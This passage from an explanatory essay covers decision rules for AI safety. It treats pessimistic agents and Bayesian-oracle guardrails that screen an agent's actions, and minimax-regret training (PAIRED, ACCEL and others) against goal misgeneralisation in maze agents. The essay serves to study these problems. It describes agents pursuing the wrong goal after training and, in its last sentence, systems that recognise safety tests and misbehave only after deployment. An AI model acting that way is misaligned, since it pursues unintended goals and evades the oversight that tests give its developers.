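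Those proofs did not provide a fast way to compute the learner's choices. Kosoy and Pathak give one for a case in which both the arms and the outcomes form a ball (in the geometric sense) and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations. The learner keeps an estimate of which average outcomes each arm allows and plays the arm with the best worst case under that estimate. When the average outcome is too far from the estimate, the learner enlarges the estimate and chooses again. Their own version checked only at fixed intervals, and its regret grew with the two-thirds power of the number of rounds. The version that GPT-6 Astra helped them develop checks after every round, and its regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

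Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the shape that represents probabilities over a finite list of outcomes) or letting the arms form a general polytope (a shape with flat faces). A standard algorithm for adversarial bandits can still handle a finite list of arms. A developer choosing among three acts would have no difficulty, but one tuning dozens of continuous safety settings might.

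These learners explore optimistically, which is a more serious limitation for catastrophic risks. Kosoy's algorithm picks the hypothesis with the highest achievable payoff among those that still look plausible, then plays the best arm for it. In the release example, such a learner would begin with full release, because the system might be sound, and learn from the result whether it was. The regret bound allows for mistakes like this, and it grows with the range of payoffs. Such mistakes are acceptable when the learner can recover and try again, but not if the first one is irreversible.

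The list must still include a true hypothesis, although that hypothesis can be incomplete. A hypothesis that contains every possible distribution is always true, but the agent then has only the guarantee of plain maximin.

### Acting on the worst plausible model

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that avoids optimistic exploration. The agent keeps a Bayesian posterior over a list of models of the world. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, then picks the policy with the best worst-case expected reward across those models. Instead of experimenting, it can defer to a mentor, such as a human. Cohen and Hutter prove that if the true model is on the list and the agent is pessimistic enough, it is very unlikely to cause an event of a kind that has never happened before.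 Over time, it does at least as well as the mentor and defers less and less.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to a guardrail that screens another system's actions. In one version, the guardrail multiplies each hypothesis's posterior probability by the chance of harm under that hypothesis, then picks the hypothesis with the largest product. It uses that hypothesis's chance of harm as a cautious estimate and blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

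Suppose an agent proposes an action and three hypotheses remain.

| Hypothesis | Posterior probability | Chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| B | 9% | 5% | 0.45% |
| C | 1% | 40% | 0.40% |

An ordinary Bayesian adds the products and gets 0.94%, so the action would pass a ceiling of 1%. The guardrail picks B, which gives 5%, and blocks the action. A pessimistic agent that covers 95% of the posterior considers A and B, and also plans for 5%. If it covers 99.5%, it includes C and plans for 40%. Its designer therefore has to decide how improbable a hypothesis must be for the agent to ignore it, much as a regulator has to set the limits of a range of priors.

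Bengio and colleagues later included such a guardrail in Scientist AI (2025), a wider proposal for a system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. The proofs for both the pessimistic agent and the guardrail require the list to contain a complete true model. The infra-Bayesian work relaxes that requirement.

Suppose the list includes a dangerous system that passes every test, with a prior of 1%. After five clean results, a Bayesian still chooses full release, but the guardrail blocks it because this hypothesis has the largest product. If nobody has thought of such a system, each clean result lowers the guardrail's estimate of the risk from release. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis could cover the system without anyone having imagined it, by leaving open how behaviour after release relates to behaviour under test. But if the hypothesis puts no limit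 on that relationship, no test result can be evidence that the system is safe, and maximin over the original two states again chooses withholding.

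## Training agents to minimise their largest regret

An AI agent that behaves well in every test may have the right goal, or a different goal that produces the same behaviour in those tests. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent trained towards one goal competently pursues another in new situations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

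Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, train a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes. The cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so going to the corner earns almost the same reward as going to the cheese. The decision rule behind the training can affect which of the two the mouse learns to do.

### Why average reward permits the wrong goal

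Each maze layout is a *level*, which corresponds to a state in the release example, and the policy the mouse learns is its decision rule. *Domain randomisation*, the standard training method, draws levels at random from a fixed distribution and adjusts the policy to raise the average return. The distribution acts as a prior, so the training is a search for a Bayes rule.

Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in one training level in 1,000, and returns range from 0 to 1. A mouse that has learned the wrong goal, and always goes to the corner, then loses at most 0.001 in average return. Training rarely finds the exact best policy, and a process that stops within 0.01 of the best average return could easily produce this mouse. If the cheese is never in the corner after deployment, the mouse could lose nearly all of its return.

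Going to the corner is a dominated policy, because going to the cheese is just as good when the cheese is in the corner and better when it isn't. An exact Bayes rule for this distribution would reject the corner policy, since levels where the cheese is elsewhere have a positive probability. The problem arises when training stops slightly short of the best policy. To guarantee an average regret of at most 0.01 on those levels, training would have to come within 0.00001 of the best average return across all levels.

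### PAIRED

Training for minimax regret replaces the fixed distribution with an *adversary*, a program that picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. As long as the mouse ignores the cheese, mazes with the cheese away from the corner have the highest regret. The adversary keeps picking these mazes until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced this kind of training. Developers specify what can vary between levels, such as the positions of walls, and an algorithm chooses the settings. The paper matches training methods to the rules that Milnor compared. Domain randomisation corresponds to giving every state equal probability, an adversary that minimises the agent's return corresponds to maximin, and the paper's own algorithm,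 PAIRED, corresponds to minimax regret.

Calculating regret requires the best possible return, which is usually unknown, so PAIRED estimates it with another agent.

1. The adversary builds a level.
2. Two agents attempt it several times: the *protagonist*, which the developers want to train, and the *antagonist*.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
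4. The protagonist learns to lower this estimate, while the antagonist and the adversary learn to raise it.

The adversary gains nothing from an unsolvable maze, because both agents fail. If faster solutions earn more reward, the adversary gains most from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. The mazes then become harder as the protagonist improves.

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist follows minimax regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which neither the protagonist nor the other two acting together could gain by changing strategy. They also show that minimax regret selects an agent that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided such an agent exists and successes differ from one another by less than they differ from failures. Suppose, for example, that every success earns between 0.8 and 1 and every failure between 0 and 0.1.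 An agent that succeeds in every solvable level has a regret of at most 0.2, while an agent that fails in even one has a regret of at least 0.7. The release example with the larger benefits doesn't meet the condition on successes and failures, since good results there differ by thousands and a catastrophe is only 1000 worse than withholding.

On two difficult human-designed mazes, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained against a maximin adversary succeeded in 10% and 0%, and those trained on random levels never succeeded.

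### Replaying and editing levels

An adversary that builds levels from scratch is difficult to train. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) instead adapted a method called *prioritised level replay*. A generator produces random levels, the algorithm estimates the agent's regret on each, and a buffer keeps the levels with the highest estimates for training.

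The original method also trained the agent on newly generated levels, which Jiang and colleagues proved weakens the guarantee. If a share 1 − *p* of training uses random levels, the agent's largest regret at equilibrium can exceed the minimum by up to 2(1 − *p*) times the range of returns. With returns between 0 and 1 and 10% random levels, the excess could reach 0.2. Their robust version trains only on levels from the buffer, and it performed better on unfamiliar mazes and racetracks despite learning from less data.

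Replay can only keep levels that the generator happens to produce. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces ACCEL, an algorithm that makes small random edits to high-regret levels, such as adding a wall, and keeps the edited levels that also have high regret. It assumes that similar levels have similar regret. Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL built complicated mazes. On average over the middle half of the results, its agents solved nearly all the test mazes, while those trained with robust replay solved fewer than 80%.

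These methods estimate regret from the agent's own results and predictions. *Maximum Monte Carlo* takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved on a level and subtracts the return it now expects. If the agent once earned 0.9 and now expects 0.2, the estimate is 0.7. *Positive value loss* averages the amounts by which results exceed the agent's predictions. Both can miss a large regret. If an agent could earn 1 but expects 0.2 and has never earned more than that, both methods estimate its regret as zero.

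### Two theorems about the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume finitely many levels, situations and actions, and that the agent can see which level it is in. In an ordinary level, every policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the true one. In a telling level, at least one policy that is best for the wrong goal has a true return more than *C* below the maximum. Telling levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment.

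Their theorem about average return also assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training finds some policy within ε of the best average. If α is no greater than ε, at least one such policy pursues the wrong goal perfectly in deployment, and its average true return there falls short of the best by more than β*C*. With α at 0.1%, ε at 1%, β at 100% and *C* at 0.9, the shortfall exceeds 0.9. Training could therefore produce such a policy, though the theorem does not show that this is likely.

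By the theorem about minimax regret, any policy whose largest expected regret is within ε of the smallest achievable has an average true return in deployment within ε of the best, whatever the mix of levels there. Because the agent can see which level it is in, a single policy can be best in all of them, so the smallest achievable value of the largest regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore at most ε on average over any mix. If the adversary finds only levels whose regret is within η of the highest, the bound becomes ε + η.

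The theorem's condition is hard to meet in training, because keeping regret below 1% in every level is much more demanding than keeping it below 1% on average. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that, conversely, any policy that comes within ε of the best return under every possible mix of levels must approximately minimise the largest regret. Developers who want that much protection therefore have to meet this condition, whatever method they use.

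### The three grid-world tasks

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three tasks set in 13-by-13 mazes. They varied the share of telling levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and then evaluated the agents on a set of levels where nearly all were telling.

| Task | Ordinary levels | Telling levels | Wrong goal | Share of telling levels that domain randomisation needed |
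|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese elsewhere | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys beyond those needed to open chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, agents trained by domain randomisation still did well in ordinary levels, but they competently pursued the wrong goal in levels where it required different behaviour from the intended goal. Their failures were therefore due to goal misgeneralisation rather than a general lack of skill.

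The regret-based methods were robust replay and ACCEL. Each used either a practical estimate of regret, based on the highest return achieved so far, or an exact calculation of the best possible return, which is feasible in mazes this small. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, every combination was robust when 1% of levels were telling, and some were robust with fewer. ACCEL with exact best returns was robust in all three tasks at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Developers would rarely have exact best returns for larger problems.

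Longer training was only a partial substitute for regret-based methods. In the dish task with 0.1% telling levels, domain randomisation gradually stopped misgeneralising when training continued past the standard 200 million steps. With a smaller share of telling levels, it was still less robust after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

The thresholds of 1% and 10% depend on the details of each task. In the dish task, the designers gave the agent six copies of the dish's location and only one of the cheese's, which made the wrong goal easier to learn. With one copy of each, every method was fairly robust even when telling levels were rare. In an earlier experiment with a coin game, 2% was enough. The agents were also small, each trained in under two hours on a single graphics processor, so a developer of large language models can't treat any of these percentages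 as a safety margin.

### Where the adversary failed

In the keys-and-chests task, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomisation. Chests are scarce in the levels the agent most needs to train on, so it is unlikely to achieve a high return there by chance. The highest return so far then understates the best achievable return, so the estimated regret is too small and the adversary passes over those levels. This bias seems to have harmed ACCEL more than replay because ACCEL can fill its buffer with edited copies of levels.

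The adversaries also couldn't produce cases that were absent from training. Replay could only keep telling levels that the generator had made. In the main experiments, ACCEL could create more telling levels by editing existing ones, but not by editing ordinary levels. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, for example, its edits changed the walls and the mouse's starting point but never moved the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that moved it, ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation even with no telling levels in the original distribution. To allow such edits, however, a designer has to recognise that the cheese's position might vary.

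### Levels that nobody can solve

Maximin, in which the adversary minimises the agent's return, can't distinguish a good agent from a useless one if the list includes a maze where walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. Every policy earns 0 in that maze, so every policy has the same worst-case return. Regret there is also 0, since no policy could have done better, so an adversary looking for high regret has no reason to pick it.

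Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried maximin versions of replay and ACCEL. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, about 80% of the levels in the buffer were unsolvable under most training mixes, compared with about 18% of randomly generated ordinary levels. The agents failed even in ordinary mazes, probably because they almost never received a reward to learn from. Dennis and colleagues had similarly found that a maximin adversary drove a simulated hopping robot's reward to zero once it could push at full strength, whereas PAIRED kept the task feasible.

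Removing the unsolvable levels would help only partly. If the best possible return in the hardest remaining maze is 0.3, an agent that earns 0.3 in every maze satisfies maximin, even if it could earn 1 in some of them.

### Regret that no agent can avoid

Minimax regret has a similar problem when the agent can't see everything relevant about its level. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) describe two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, with the goal on the left in one and on the right in the other. Reaching the goal earns 1 and missing it earns −1. The agent can only guess, so its expected regret is 1 in both mazes. In ordinary mazes the highest reward is 0.9, so regret can't exceed that. An ideal adversary therefore ends up choosing only T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve an ordinary one.

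Such an agent still minimises its largest regret, although an agent that guesses in the T-mazes and also solves the ordinary ones dominates it. The theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues doesn't protect against this either. When the agent can't see its level, the bound on its shortfall grows by the difference between the unavoidable regret under the adversary's mix and that in deployment. For an agent deployed in ordinary mazes, that difference is 1, which is more than the 0.9 at stake.

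Beukman and colleagues refine the rule by applying it in rounds. Once the agent has reached minimax regret, they fix its behaviour in every situation that could arise in the levels already chosen. The adversary then picks from the remaining levels, the agent learns how to act in situations where its behaviour is not yet fixed, and the process repeats. They prove that each round preserves the original bound and never raises the largest regret on the remaining levels.

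One of their tests has 64 levers, of which one is correct. The adversary can hide which one it is, and the rewards and penalties are ten times as large when it does. When the answer was hidden, agents trained by robust replay and by the refined method both succeeded about once in 64 tries, the best possible rate. When the answer was visible, the refined method's agent always chose correctly, but the robust replay agent did badly because it had hardly ever trained on levels with a visible answer.

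AI agents that act on computer networks could face the same problem. If an agent can't tell whether a target is real or simulated, and the right action depends on which it is, an adversary could devote all the agent's training to that dilemma and neglect cases where the agent could still improve. Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their tasks to contain unavoidable regret, and that it has rarely been a serious problem in standard benchmarks. This is partly because existing methods estimate regret poorly, so better estimates could make the problem more common. The refined method also requires information about which situations can arise in which levels, and that may be impractical to obtain outside simple tasks.

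### Better estimates of regret

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, examined the usual estimates of regret in a simulated robot-navigation task and found that they tracked the agent's success rate instead. Agents were therefore spending much of their training on levels they had already mastered. Exact regret worked well where the researchers could calculate it. For other tasks, they proposed scoring each level by *learnability*, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate on that level. The score is highest for levels the agent solves half the time.

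They also proposed a stricter test than measuring performance on a few hand-made levels. It samples 10,000 solvable levels, finds the small percentage on which an agent does worst, and runs the agent on those again. Agents trained on learnable levels did significantly better on this test than those trained with the older methods. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts the same score for complex worlds where nobody can calculate exact regret.

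Learnability, however, has a serious weakness as a defence against goal misgeneralisation. A mouse that always goes to the corner and stays there never reaches cheese placed elsewhere. Its success rate on those levels is zero, so their learnability is also zero, as it would be if they were unsolvable. Yet the mouse's regret on those levels is as high as it can be. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralisation.

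Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, look for rare, difficult levels, such as mazes in which a locked door blocks the only route until the agent fetches a key. They estimate regret by comparing the agent's highest expected return during a run with how the run turned out. If the expected return rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then falls to 0.1, the estimate is roughly 0.7. They also generate each level while the agent explores it, which makes it easier to learn which features caused the difficulty. The combination consistently outperformed earlier methods, especially in larger mazes. But to avoid rewarding unsolvable levels, they give a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved, so training would again fail to correct a mouse that has never reached the displaced cheese.

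*TRACED* (2025) corrects the regret estimates by adding a term to positive value loss for errors in predicting how the environment will change. The most direct approach is to train a separate agent on each level until it is close to optimal. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this is computationally demanding, so with a fixed amount of compute, more accurate estimates mean checking fewer levels. A developer looking for a rare dangerous case needs accurate estimates across a wide range of levels.

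### The reward and the list of levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the telling levels. If it isn't, training for minimax regret can do more harm than training for average reward. Suppose reaching the cheese earns 1, but a programming error in one maze out of 100,000 pays 5 for running into a particular wall. Domain randomisation would hardly ever produce that maze. An adversary that could calculate regret exactly would find a shortfall of at least 4 there and train the mouse on that maze until it ran into the wall. Developers are also least likely to have checked the reward in rare situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain in such cases.

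Their guarantee also covers only the levels that the adversary can choose. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result. If two goals favour exactly the same policies in every training situation but very different ones elsewhere, training can produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong goal outside those situations. Reordering or repeating the training levels can't prevent this, because both goals favour the same policies in all of them.

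Researchers are widening the range of levels. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) applies regret to combinations of an environment and the other agents in it, so the adversary can vary both. *COvolve* (2026) uses language models to generate both the environments and the policies in a two-player game. Such methods may reach cases the designers hadn't thought of, but a wider range still isn't guaranteed to include the dangerous ones.

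A different approach is to use an agent's training to predict which goal it will pursue. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this with more than 100 training procedures, testing each on over 250 unfamiliar environments. With reliable predictions, a developer could foresee a wrong goal even when no training level would reveal it.

If a system can recognise simulated levels, as some models recognise safety tests, and misbehaves only after deployment, those levels may never reveal the misbehaviour.
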